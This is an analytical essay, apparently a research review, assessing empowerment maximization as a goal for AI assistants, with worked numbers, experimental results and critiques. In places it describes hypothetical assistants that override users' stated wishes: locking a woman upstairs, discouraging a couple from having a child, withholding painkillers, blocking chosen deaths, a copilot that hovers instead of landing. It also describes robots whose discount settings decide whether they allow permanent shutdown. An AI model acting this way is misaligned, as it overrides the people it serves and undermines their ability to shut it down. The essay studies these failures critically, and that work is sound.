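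Heitzig and Potham suggest limiting such dependence by making the robot assume that its chance of breaking down at each step is greater than 1 − γ_r. At γ_r = 0.99, that is more than 1% per step. A robot that expects to fail soon gains less from making people rely on it, and it should also lose less, by its own calculation, when somebody destroys it. But the designer would be adding this assumption to change the robot's behaviour, whether or not it matched the real rate of breakdowns.

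### Leaving the short term to learned values

Cannell concedes that his argument for empowerment does not cover short-term aims. If someone is deciding whether to spend $100 on a nice meal, an assistant that maximizes only their empowerment will always favour keeping the money. He says that empowerment approximates only what people want in the long term, beyond some reasonable cutoff, which is why his essay's title says "almost". He would use learned values for the short-term part, which he expects to be much easier to model.

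Cannell is probably right that short-term values are easier to learn. A machine can observe what someone chooses to eat about ninety times a month, and their tastes have little time to change between meals, whereas it can't collect that many records of how the same person spends their old age. But the short term still contains the ambiguities that make value learning hard, as in the two-step detour round the wet floor and Alice's single call in the poker game. An assistant built on Cannell's plan would therefore need assumptions about how people choose, at least for everything before the cutoff.

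It would also need a rule for combining the two parts. One possibility is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t u(s_t)+c\,\gamma^{T}\,\mathcal{E}(s_T)$$

where *u* is the learned short-term value, 𝓔 is the person's empowerment at the cutoff *T*, and *c* says how much one bit is worth in units of *u*. Suppose the meal is worth 1, and keeping the $100 would add 0.01 bits at the cutoff. Leaving the discount aside, the assistant recommends the meal if *c* is below 100 and saving if it is above. Better data about the person's taste in food would help with *u*, but the designer would still have to choose *c*.

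The cutoff is just as hard to set. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that setting the cutoff too early makes the assistant short-sighted, while setting it too late means the assistant never lets people spend their money. The second problem is worse if the cutoff moves. If the cutoff is always thirty years away, the assistant makes the same comparison every evening, so if it recommends saving once, it will keep recommending it for the rest of the person's life.

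Cannell answered that people die, which limits how far ahead it makes sense to save, and that people who could live indefinitely would probably be more patient. Elsewhere he suggests matching the assistant's discount rate to people's own, but warns that going too far in this direction would weaken the convergence between empowerment and other goals. This seriously constrains his proposal, because the argument for empowerment works best with a discount factor close to 1, and an assistant that serves people's near-term wants, such as dinner, needs a lower one.

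### Can measurement settle the horizon?

A designer who wanted to avoid judging between present and future might, for example, set the horizon at the point where the robot's predictions become unreliable. Cannell says that discount rates arise from uncertainty about plans, so a machine with better foresight should discount less. However, Heitzig and Potham's measure of capability already includes the probability that a plan will fail. Discounting the same goal for uncertainty counts that risk twice, unless the robot's model has left something out. And if a robot stops counting where its predictions become poor, it gives no weight to what happens afterwards, whatever the technical reason for stopping.

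Another candidate is people's own patience. A researcher could ask volunteers to choose between $100 now and a larger sum next month. Somebody who is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a month has a discount factor of about 0.91 per month for money. That could inform γ_h, but it is information about what the person values, and the choice may reflect an impulse they regret. It is also little help in choosing γ_r, which covers the power of people who are not yet born and cannot take part.

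Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative in which the robot first combines each person's power over their lifetime, using a discount factor that could take life expectancy into account. If one person has a 99% chance of surviving each year and another has a 90% chance, their power in ten years' time would have weights of 0.90 and 0.35. An actuary can supply those figures, but using them makes the robot do less to protect the second person's future control, which needs a moral defence.

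Not discounting isn't neutral either, because it treats a ten-year delay the same as a ten-minute one. Small differences between discount factors also have large effects over long periods. With one-year steps, γ_r = 0.99 gives people's power a century from now 37% of the weight of power today, and γ_r = 0.9 gives it less than 0.003%.

A designer may not need an exact γ_r for every decision. Any value above 0.92 leads the robot to rebuild the front entrance, so people who disagree about how much weight to give the future can often still agree on what to do. But suppose a step is a day in both the entrance and the shutdown examples, and one designer chooses 0.93 and another chooses 0.96. Consequences lose half their weight in about ten days at 0.93 and about seventeen days at 0.96. Both robots rebuild the entrance, but only the one using 0.93 lets people shut it down permanently.

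## When people want something other than more options

An assistant with an accurate human model, a sensible description of the world and a well-chosen horizon could still work against what somebody wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls this perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, and gives the example of a family choosing to have a child. Parents have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

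### Having a choice and using it

Suppose a couple could go to any of 64 places next summer without a baby but only 8 with one, and the assistant counts each combination of place and family as a separate outcome. Before they decide whether to have a child, they can reach 64 + 8 = 72 outcomes, or 6.17 bits. They would have 6 bits if they were unable to have a child, and they will have 3 once they have one. The ability to have a child therefore adds 0.17 bits, and having one removes 3.17. An assistant that maximizes bits has a reason to protect the couple's fertility, but a much stronger reason to keep them from having a child. If they wait a year, they will have 6.17 bits again, so the assistant will favour waiting every year.

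Describing family life in more detail wouldn't solve the problem. If the designer listed everything parents can do with a child, having one might raise the score, but then the assistant would push couples who don't want children into parenthood. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure gives only slightly more credit for having what you want than for being able to get it. An attained goal counts as 1, and with γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a goal the person could certainly attain in the next step counts as 0.98.

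Cannell points out that children can help their parents live longer, which gives the assistant some reason to favour having them. But he accepts in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI built to empower a few specific people "may seek to end reproduction". He expects this tendency to break down as the AI's concern extends to more of humanity. He may be right, but such an AI would allow the birth for the sake of humanity's options and would still give no weight to the parents' wish for a child.

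In *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, Zhao objects that people do not always want to be as empowered as possible, and gives this as one reason for not pursuing a research project on empowerment. People sometimes want to commit themselves and accept the consequences, as when tourists shut themselves in a submarine or environmentalists volunteer to be tied to a tree. Zhao also mentions the lunar lander copilot that hovered and would not land. Cannell replied that the tourists are exchanging one kind of power for another, since they get knowledge and a good story to tell their friends. That could be true of some tourists, but it would be a strange account of the protesters, who want to be hard to move.

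### Fun and relief from pain

The commenter who asked Cannell about the pet turtle also objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI with an empowerment objective would pursue different things for us than we want for ourselves.

Suppose someone with a back injury could spend the evening in eight ways, and a strong painkiller would leave them too drowsy for all but two. Taking it lowers their score for available options by 2 bits, and the relief adds nothing to the score, so the assistant has a reason to withhold the pill. Cannell's plan to use learned values for short-term wants would cover relief for a single evening, but back pain can last for thirty years, and then relief is a long-term want too.

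Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an AI of this kind would have an incentive to make people lose interest in spending what they accumulate. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can keep it higher by removing wishes that people would use up options to fulfill. If it persuaded the couple that they didn't want a child after all, they would keep their 6.17 bits.

Cannell responds to this worry by having the AI maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048. The AI would have no reason to interfere with how they use it after that. This works for wishes that can wait. But a child born in 2040 would be eight in 2048 and would still limit the family's holidays, so the AI would have the same reason to discourage the couple from having the child.

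### Someone who wants to die

Zhao credits a commenter called JenniferRM with the hardest case. She imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding she had lived long enough. Cannell agreed that an AI optimizing solely for her empowerment would always favor keeping her alive. He added that an AI empowering all of humanity might allow some suicides, because they would barely reduce total empowerment.

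Cannell argues that preventing suicide is the right result. In his example, a cosmic ray strikes the brain of a happy man called Bob and causes a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Bob would have wanted somebody to prevent this, and even now he would probably take a cure if one existed. Cannell says that most people who want to die would likewise choose to end their suffering without dying if they could. He also argues that most people prefer others to stay alive, and that this preference would prevail in an AI that combined everyone's wishes. He therefore considers it a point in favour of empowerment that it would also prevent suicide.

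The argument about Bob is persuasive, but it depends on what Bob wanted before the accident and what he would choose if he could be cured. An assistant that maximizes empowerment considers neither. It would treat Bob the same as a patient with an incurable illness who has thought about euthanasia for years and lives in a country where it is legal. Agreement about Bob is therefore weak evidence that the objective tracks people's values.

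Counting bits also gives the assistant the wrong reason to keep people alive. Someone with 1,024 possible outcomes loses 10 bits by dying, while someone whose disability leaves them only two loses 1 bit. Unless the designers give extra weight to people with little power, the assistant has the least reason to protect those with the fewest options, however much they want to live.

### The gate at the top of the stairs

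In a separate discussion, a critic reminded Cannell that people often restrict themselves for safety, for example by putting gates on stairs, limiting the sale of dangerous drugs and designing sockets that cover live wires. Cannell replied that long-term empowerment already favours these measures, because death and disability remove far more options than a gate does. Addiction also removes options, he argued, so someone can gain by committing in advance never to use a drug.

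The critic answered that a perfectly rational person would avoid the fall or the addiction without help, so the AI needs a model of human irrationality to calculate that the gate is empowering. The critic thought that most of the difficulty of the original problem lies in building that model. Cannell disagreed, arguing that a small child doesn't understand why the gate is there but the AI does, and that the child's empowerment should be calculated from the AI's own better knowledge of the world.

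A toddler upstairs in a two-story house with four rooms on each floor can reach eight rooms if the stairs are open, which is 3 bits, and four if the gate is shut, which is 2 bits. Suppose every fall is fatal. Channel capacity still counts the careful steps that would get the toddler down safely, even if the toddler is unlikely to find them. Knowing more about stairs doesn't change this, so the critic is right that a robot relying on capacity alone leaves the stairs open.

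The gate can score higher if the robot also predicts how often the toddler will fall. Let *q* be the chance of a fall each day, and let the robot add up the toddler's bits over all future days with a discount factor γ:

$$\text{stairs open:}\ \frac{3}{1-\gamma(1-q)}\qquad \text{gate shut:}\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.999, the totals are:

| Chance of a fall each day | Stairs open | Gate shut |
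| --- | --- | --- |
| none | **3,000** | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | **2,728** | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,501 | **2,000** |

The robot shuts the gate if the chance is above about 1 in 2,000. Accident records could provide an estimate of *q*, and nobody has to explain why toddlers fall or decide whether they meant to. So Cannell is right that this case requires no theory of irrationality, though it does require predicting behaviour.

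Suppose the person upstairs is instead a woman of eighty, and her risk of falling is also high enough for the robot's calculation to favour the gate. She understands the risk and wants to go down to her kitchen every morning. The calculation doesn't include her understanding or her wishes, so the robot locks her in. To treat her differently from the toddler, it would have to count the toddler's fall as a mistake and hers as a risk she has accepted. It can't get that distinction from accident records, so the critic's objection holds in this case.

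The woman might also ask the robot to lock the gate at night, when her sleeping pills make her unsteady. Her request changes nothing, because the robot would have locked the gate anyway if the risk of a fall at night were above the threshold, and it has a reason to refuse if the risk is below it. The same calculation applies to an addictive drug, with the risk of addiction in place of the risk of a fall. As Cannell says, long-term empowerment can favour the restrictions that people choose for themselves, but it also favours imposing those restrictions on people who never asked for them.

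### Limits, permission and stated wishes

Zhao concludes that empowerment is not safe to maximize. A designer could use it as a lower limit instead. The robot would do what people ask unless that would leave them with less than a set number of bits of empowerment. It would help the couple have a child if the limit were 2 bits, since they would still have 3, but not if the limit were 4. It would refuse to help anyone die under any limit above zero.

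Designers can set such a limit without knowing anyone's goals, but they do need a view about how many options a decent life requires. The limit only rules actions out, so the robot still needs people's instructions or goal inference to decide which of the permitted actions would help.

An AI could also let people give up options by consent. One reply to Cannell recommends the rule "never without my permission" and describes an AI that suggests ways for people to empower themselves, which they can decline. Under this rule, the woman decides whether to have a gate. The robot doesn't need to know why she wants to go downstairs, so its help can remain goal-agnostic.

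But the designer has to decide whose consent counts, because the toddler would also like the gate open. The designer also needs a rule for conflicts between someone's earlier and later wishes. If the woman says at bedtime that the gate must stay locked whatever she says later, and then at three in the morning asks the robot to open it, the robot has to refuse one of her requests. The designer can settle these questions without a list of her goals, but only by taking a position on when people should be free to make their own mistakes.

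Consent must change the score as well. If the couple's decision still lowers the score from 6.17 bits to 3, the robot has a reason to talk them out of it before they consent. The designer could remove that reason by letting the robot keep full credit for any options that people give up voluntarily. But the robot could then earn credit by persuading people to give up whatever is hard to protect. For example, it could ask someone to do without their lamps so that it doesn't have to repair the wiring.

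A third repair adds a term for what the person has said they want:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)+w\,G(s)$$

G is 1 if the couple has a child and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the value of having one, in bits. The assistant supports their decision to have a child if *w* is above 3.17. It remains goal-agnostic about everything they haven't mentioned, but it needs to know this goal and how much it matters to them. Two couples can make the same request but care about it to very different degrees. Setting *w* high for every request would also make the assistant carry out passing impulses that eliminate most of people's options.

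The assistant must also interpret what people say, since "We'd like a family one day" is not a request to start now. Zhao considers a design that switches from empowering people to inferring and serving their goals whenever it detects that they intend to commit to something, but expects it to run into many familiar alignment problems. Someone who spends a month reading about adoption may have decided to adopt, or may be writing a novel about it. The assistant would have to work out which before deciding whether to protect their options or help them give some up.

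## Whether wrong assumptions do less damage than a wrong goal

Someone can accept that empowerment depends on assumptions about people, outcomes and time, and still prefer it to goal inference because mistakes in those assumptions seem to do less harm. For example, a robot that wrongly infers that a person wants room B may leave door C shut for good. If the robot instead tries to empower the person but only roughly estimates how much control each door gives, it may open the doors in an inefficient order, but the person still gets in. This property is called graceful degradation, meaning that wrong assumptions make help slower or weaker but not harmful.

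### Blocks on a grid

The main evidence is Du and colleagues' grid test, in which only the robot can move the blocks that trap a simulated person. In one scenario, four blocks surround the person at the centre of the grid, and in the other, two blocks trap them in a corner. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each kind of assistant and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

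| Assistant | Centre | Corner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.10 steps |
| infers it from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| infers it from two candidates, without the true one | 55%, 3.30 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| infers it with every cell a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| increases empowerment | 100%, 4.80 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |

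The average of 2.27 steps excludes failed trials, so it covers only the half of trials in which the person arrived.

The empowerment robot never failed, but in the centre it took two and a half times as long as a robot that knew the goal. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often the list of candidate goals omits the true one and how bad it is to be shut out. If being shut out is as bad as a delay of 1,000 steps, a robot with two candidate goals does better on average in the centre than the empowerment robot only when the true goal is missing in fewer than about one in 200 cases. That threshold rises to about one in ten if being shut out is only as bad as a delay of 50 steps.

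The comparison is also uneven because Du and colleagues gave some of the goal-inference robots a wrong list of goals, while the empowerment robot's assumptions about the person's movements were correct. Its perfect record shows that correct assumptions about control can work better than wrong assumptions about goals, but not that wrong assumptions about control are harmless.

Du and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced empowerment with their rougher variance measure. The person then reached the goal in every trial in the centre and 99% of trials in the corner, taking 6.71 and 8.79 steps on average. The rougher measure seems mostly to have slowed the person down. But Du and colleagues attribute the failure in the corner to the fact that an inaccurate measure can occasionally make the robot block the goal, which is the same harm that a wrong guess about the goal causes.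 Even in the centre, 100 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

### Why the goal-inference robot got stuck

When goal inference failed, the robot had moved a block onto the person's true goal. The person walked up to the block and waited beside it. Since they did nothing more to show where they wanted to go, the robot left the block there until time ran out.

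A wrong list of goals does not fully explain these failures. When every cell was a candidate, the list always included the true goal, but half of the trials in the centre still failed. A robot could reduce the risk before it moved by allowing for the chance that its best guess was wrong. Suppose it can put a block on either of two cells, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the first is the person's goal and a 1% chance that the second is. If it treats its best guess, a third cell, as certain, the two places look equally good. If it takes all the probabilities into account, it puts the block on the second.

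The robot could also learn from the person's waiting. Suppose that people who can reach their goal stand still on 10% of turns, and people whose goal is under a block stand still on 90%. Even if the robot starts with a 1% probability that it has covered the goal, three turns of waiting raise this to 88%, and it should move the block. If the true goal is not on the robot's list, this works only if the robot has kept some probability that the list is incomplete, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

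It is unclear how much of this the robot in the experiment did. A conference reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked how the robot's goal inference worked, and the main text of the published version describes how the robot updated its beliefs but not how it chose its moves. The failure rates may therefore reflect this robot's design more than goal inference in general.

Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would easily end the deadlock, because moving the block away from the person gives them another cell to step into. They suggest combining the two methods in future work. The robot would then still infer goals, and would use empowerment only when that inference gets stuck.

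### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Goal inference now works with far more goals than the cells of a grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both score +1 for each correct change to the building and −1 for each wrong one.

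An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. A simulated builder made 203 changes with its help and 200 alone. The assistant was useless but almost harmless, so a badly trained value learner can also fail without doing much damage, provided that its mistakes are penalized and it can choose to do nothing.

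The algorithm that worked, AssistanceZero, predicts the goal separately from choosing its actions. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these estimates to plan the assistant's moves. With the best simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's changes from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer changes with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

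The assistant can also recover from its own errors. In one case it built the walls too high, but when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the correct height and removed the others. On Du and colleagues' grid, the person could not move the block that covered their goal. In Minecraft, a person can remove a wrong block with a single action, which also gives the assistant evidence about the goal. The network also makes a separate prediction for each location instead of choosing from a short list of goals that might omit the true one, so it can treat an odd building as unlikely without ruling it out.

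These results answer the objection that goal inference cannot handle many goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the assistant on unfamiliar kinds of goals. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same dataset as its training houses, and somebody who wanted to build a maze might get much worse help. The assistant also still needed a good model of how people act. Models of people as near-optimal builders, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real players' actions badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. The researchers did not test an empowerment assistant, so their results don't show which approach would fail less badly in Minecraft.

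### Worse than acting at random

*AvE*'s method of increasing empowerment did much worse on harder tasks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the grid test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and compares *AvE*'s method with ESR, a newer method based on effective empowerment. With two blocks, *AvE*'s method does about as well as ESR and learns faster. With more blocks, *AvE*'s method does worse than an assistant that moves at random. The goal-inference methods in the comparison also fail on all but the easiest version.

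The results in the cooking game Overcooked are more striking. A simulated cook prepares dishes while the assistant moves ingredients and plates. The figures are average rewards.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
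| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In Cramped Room, the cook earned more than 13 times as much with an assistant that acted at random as with one that tried to increase the cook's empowerment. So a poor estimate of empowerment can make an assistant much worse than a random one.

ESR beats the random assistant in all three kitchens, so a defender could blame the older method's estimate rather than its objective. But the claim of graceful degradation was about what happens when the assistant's estimates are poor. ESR also estimates a different quantity from the older method and estimates it differently, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. The results do not favour value learning either, because reward inference also fell far below the random assistant in Cramped Room and did about as well as chance in the other two kitchens.

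The person's starting point may explain part of the contrast with Du and colleagues' result. On their grid, the person starts out trapped, so almost any movement of the blocks helps. A cook in a working kitchen already has a lot of control, and an assistant can reduce it by getting in the way or holding on to the plates.

### What happens to things the robot does not count

Even an assistant that estimates control perfectly can also have a description of the world that leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of error in general. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually leaves less for the others. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes.

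"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that, in its model, if a robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's goal is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers count only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of those to 7.07 and drives the other two to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.14, while total value falls from 20 to 14.14.

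Suppose the four attributes are bits of control over where a person goes, whom they talk to, who can watch them and how much noise they hear. A robot whose state representation records only the first two will sacrifice the person's privacy and quiet to increase the first two. But a robot that counted three of the four attributes would leave the person with a total of 17.32, while one that counted only one would leave them with 10. An assistant that protects many kinds of control may therefore do less damage than one that pursues a single goal.

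That reassurance depends on the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can exceed any given amount, even when the objective omits only one attribute. The proof assumes that the omitted attribute can fall low enough and that, roughly speaking, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. An objective that covers most of what matters to a person can therefore still do them great harm if it omits their health.

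However, the theorem does not automatically apply to empowerment, because it assumes that the robot can always gain by taking resources away from something it ignores. If a building has six rooms and all of them are already open, more electricity may not increase the number of places a person can reach, in which case the robot has no reason to take it from the lamps. The robot also has a reason to protect some of the things it ignores, because they support what it counts. For example, a robot that ignores hunger still has a reason to keep a person fed, because a starving person will soon be unable to go anywhere. The theorem is most worrying for things like quiet, privacy and freedom from pain, which people value even when losing them doesn't reduce the number of places they can reach.

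Giving a means slightly too much weight can also cause a large error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a robot whose reward function gives some credit for an intermediate step as well as for the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the robot then spends 99 steps earning nothing before it can reach the goal again, for an average of 1 per step. The robot still goes for the goal if being in a position to reach it earns 0.9 per step, but if that position earns 1.1, the robot stays there forever.

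Having options is such a position. A slightly excessive weight on empowerment in Du and colleagues' reward formula could therefore change the assistant's behaviour completely, as when their lander copilot hovered and kept people from landing.

### Maximizing less strictly

To limit the damage from errors in the robot's model and from whatever their measure of power misses, Heitzig and Potham propose *soft maximization*, in which the robot chooses actions at random but favours those that score well:

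$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

Q_r is the robot's estimate, in bits, of people's long-term power after action *a*. The designer has to choose the parameter β_r, which sets how strictly the robot maximizes Q_r. If β_r = 2 and the robot has two actions to choose from, it has an 80% chance of picking the one it rates 1 bit higher.

This offers little protection against large errors. Suppose a mistake in the robot's model makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than a harmless one. With β_r = 2, the robot chooses the harmless action about once in a million times. With β_r = 0.1, it does so a third of the time. If the harm is irreversible and the robot faces the same choice five times, its chance of avoiding the harm every time is still only 1 in 243. A robot with β_r = 0.1 also provides very little help, because it chooses an action that really is 1 bit better only 52% of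 the time.

Soft maximization can also cause harm when the model is right. Suppose one action helps people and 99 others each leave them 5 bits worse off than the good action would. With β_r = 1, each bad action is 32 times less likely than the good one, but the robot still picks one of the 99 bad actions 76% of the time. Soft maximization is a safeguard only if most of the other actions are harmless.

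### Protecting arbitrary goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. In the first, the robot leaves unchanged every attribute its objective omits, so any gain in the objective is a real gain for people. This seems to require the robot to protect things nobody has listed. In the second, people revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that regular revisions can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and always has an objective that includes the attributes people care about most at that moment. This remedy requires people to keep telling the robot what matters to them, which is a form of value learning.

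*Attainable utility preservation* attempts this. The designer gives the robot its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the robot could pursue the auxiliary rewards:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

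Q_i is the most the robot could get from auxiliary reward *i* after an action, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing. SCALE keeps the units of the rewards from mattering, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel across a flower bed, for a reward of 1, or along a path, for 0.9. If it does nothing, it can attain 10 on each of three random goals. If it crosses the flowers, it can attain 10, 4 and 7, a total change of 9. The penalty is this change divided by a scale of 30 and multiplied by λ, which gives 0.3λ. The path leaves all three values unchanged and so has no penalty. The robot therefore takes the path whenever λ is above one third, even though nobody specified that flowers matter.

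*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, robots with random auxiliary rewards completed their tasks and avoided side effects, even though nobody had defined what counts as a side effect. The method also tended to preserve the robot's ability to pursue the correct reward function when that function was not in the auxiliary set. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. In these worlds, preserving the ability to pursue a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects.

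This is good evidence that a crude list of goals can limit damage. Breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, so it hardly matters which goals are on the list. But the evidence supports preserving options, whereas an assistant that maximizes empowerment tries to increase them. The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, so a robot that gained new abilities by opening a door would be penalized for that too. If avoiding the penalty were the robot's only objective, its safest action would always be to do nothing.

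The method also protects the robot's own abilities, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out, whereas Du and colleagues measure the person's. If a small robot pushes a sofa into a hallway, it may still get past easily, but someone in a wheelchair may not. The designer also still has to set λ, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety and no guarantee about how often the robot will fall short of that level.

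### When mistakes only slow people down

Small estimation errors have limited effects whether a robot maximizes a person's empowerment or a reward. Suppose the robot's estimate of the person's empowerment after each action is never off by more than δ bits. The action the robot rates highest can then be at most 2δ bits worse than the best one, because the robot can overrate the first by at most δ and underrate the second by at most δ. The same argument applies to a robot that estimates reward, with δ in units of reward.

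The two guarantees protect different things. Shutting any one of four open rooms loses 0.42 bits. An error of a quarter of a bit allows a loss of up to half a bit, so the robot might shut room C and stay within that limit. If all the rooms were equally popular, three people in four would not mind, but the person who wants C would get nothing.

A wrong assumption does limited damage when it only makes the robot slow to add options, as on Du and colleagues' grid, without reducing what the person can already do. It does more damage when it leads the robot to take options away. A robot that mistakes varied wishes for random choices may shut three doors out of four. One that maximizes effective empowerment may shut the only door a settled person uses. A robot that doesn't record privacy or quiet may remove them for a tiny gain elsewhere.

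How long the harm lasts depends on whether the person can correct the robot. If someone keeps knocking on a door that the robot is keeping shut, a robot that infers goals can treat the knocking as evidence of what they want, as long as their goal is one it considers possible. A robot that considers only what people can do learns nothing from the knocking, because its model already included the person's ability to knock. It will keep the door shut for as long as its assumptions stay wrong, unless its designers have given it some other way to take complaints into account.

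## How much the experiments relied on knowledge of the task

The people on Du and colleagues' grid and in the Overcooked kitchens were all simulated. Du and colleagues also tested their method with 20 real people, and Ellis and colleagues tested theirs with 18. The results of both tests favoured empowerment, but both assistants used information about what their users were trying to do.

### Twenty people and a moon lander

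Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The landing site changes from game to game, and most people find the game very hard. A copilot program receives the player's commands and can replace bad ones.

Du and colleagues trained one copilot with an empowerment bonus (strictly, a bonus for how widely the craft's possible final positions spread out) and one without. After 25 practice games, each participant played 50 games with each copilot. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either copilot, and they did not tell participants how the copilots differed. Participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the copilot trained without the bonus and 33% with the one trained with it. A difference this consistent would be very unlikely to arise by chance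 (p < 0.0001).

The survey results were weaker. Participants answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Asking several questions raises the odds that at least one result looks significant by chance, so Du and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of questions.

| Statement | With bonus | Without | Corrected p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | **0.007** |
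| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot's help increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| The copilot improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.672 |
| The copilot gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |
| The copilot did not give enough assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.98 |

Only the first difference remains statistically significant after the correction. All seven favour the empowerment copilot, so a larger study might confirm some of the others. But the evidence that the copilot helped people land is much stronger than the evidence that they felt in control, even though the method is supposed to increase people's control.

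### What the copilot had to go on

Du and colleagues' general formula for the reward leaves out the person's goal, but in Lunar Lander they also rewarded the copilot for landing at the player's site. The copilot could not see the site, but it had a record of the player's last 20 commands. If the player keeps steering left, the site is probably on the left, and a copilot that learns this will earn more reward.

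Du and colleagues took this design from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who divide the reward into a part the designer knows and a part that depends on what the user privately wants. With the empowerment bonus, the lander copilot's reward becomes

$$R=R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{feedback}}+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

R_feedback signals whether the copilot has given the user what they wanted. Reddy and colleagues say that their copilot infers the user's private information implicitly from the user's input. Du and colleagues describe the method the same way but add that such inference is incredibly hard in this game. A conference reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper therefore called the design a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented help, and asked why the reward included landing at all if the design was not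 such a combination.

The copilot had also learned from a pilot that knew the goal. Before playing 50 games with each participant, it played 500 with a simulated pilot. The researchers made this pilot by training a good one that could see the landing site, then making it repeat its previous action 85% of the time. Another reviewer doubted whether the copilot learned anything from the games with a person.

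Du and colleagues tested copilots with four such flawed pilots. The good pilot landed 58.2% of the time by itself.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

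A pilot that does nothing gives the copilot no information about the site, so the 9.7% must come from the copilot's own flying and some luck. The pilot that steers sideways shows where the site is, yet the copilot with the bonus did hardly any better with that pilot. So the copilot may not have been very good at working out the goal. It still learned how to land from a landing reward, which an assistant that only maximized empowerment would not have.

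### Why the copilot hovered

Du and colleagues chose the weight on empowerment, c_emp, by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and keeping 0.001, which performed best as measured by successful landings. They therefore used knowledge of the goal a second time, to decide how much empowerment should count.

Raising the weight made the copilot concentrate on steadying the craft. If the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and just hovered, because a craft in the air has more options left than one on the ground.

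Suppose, with invented numbers, that landing earns 100, running out of time costs 100, and the bonus before weighting is 13 for each step in the air and 0 on the ground. Leaving discounting aside, hovering for 1,000 steps beats landing at once if

$$13{,}000\,c_{\text{emp}}-100>100$$

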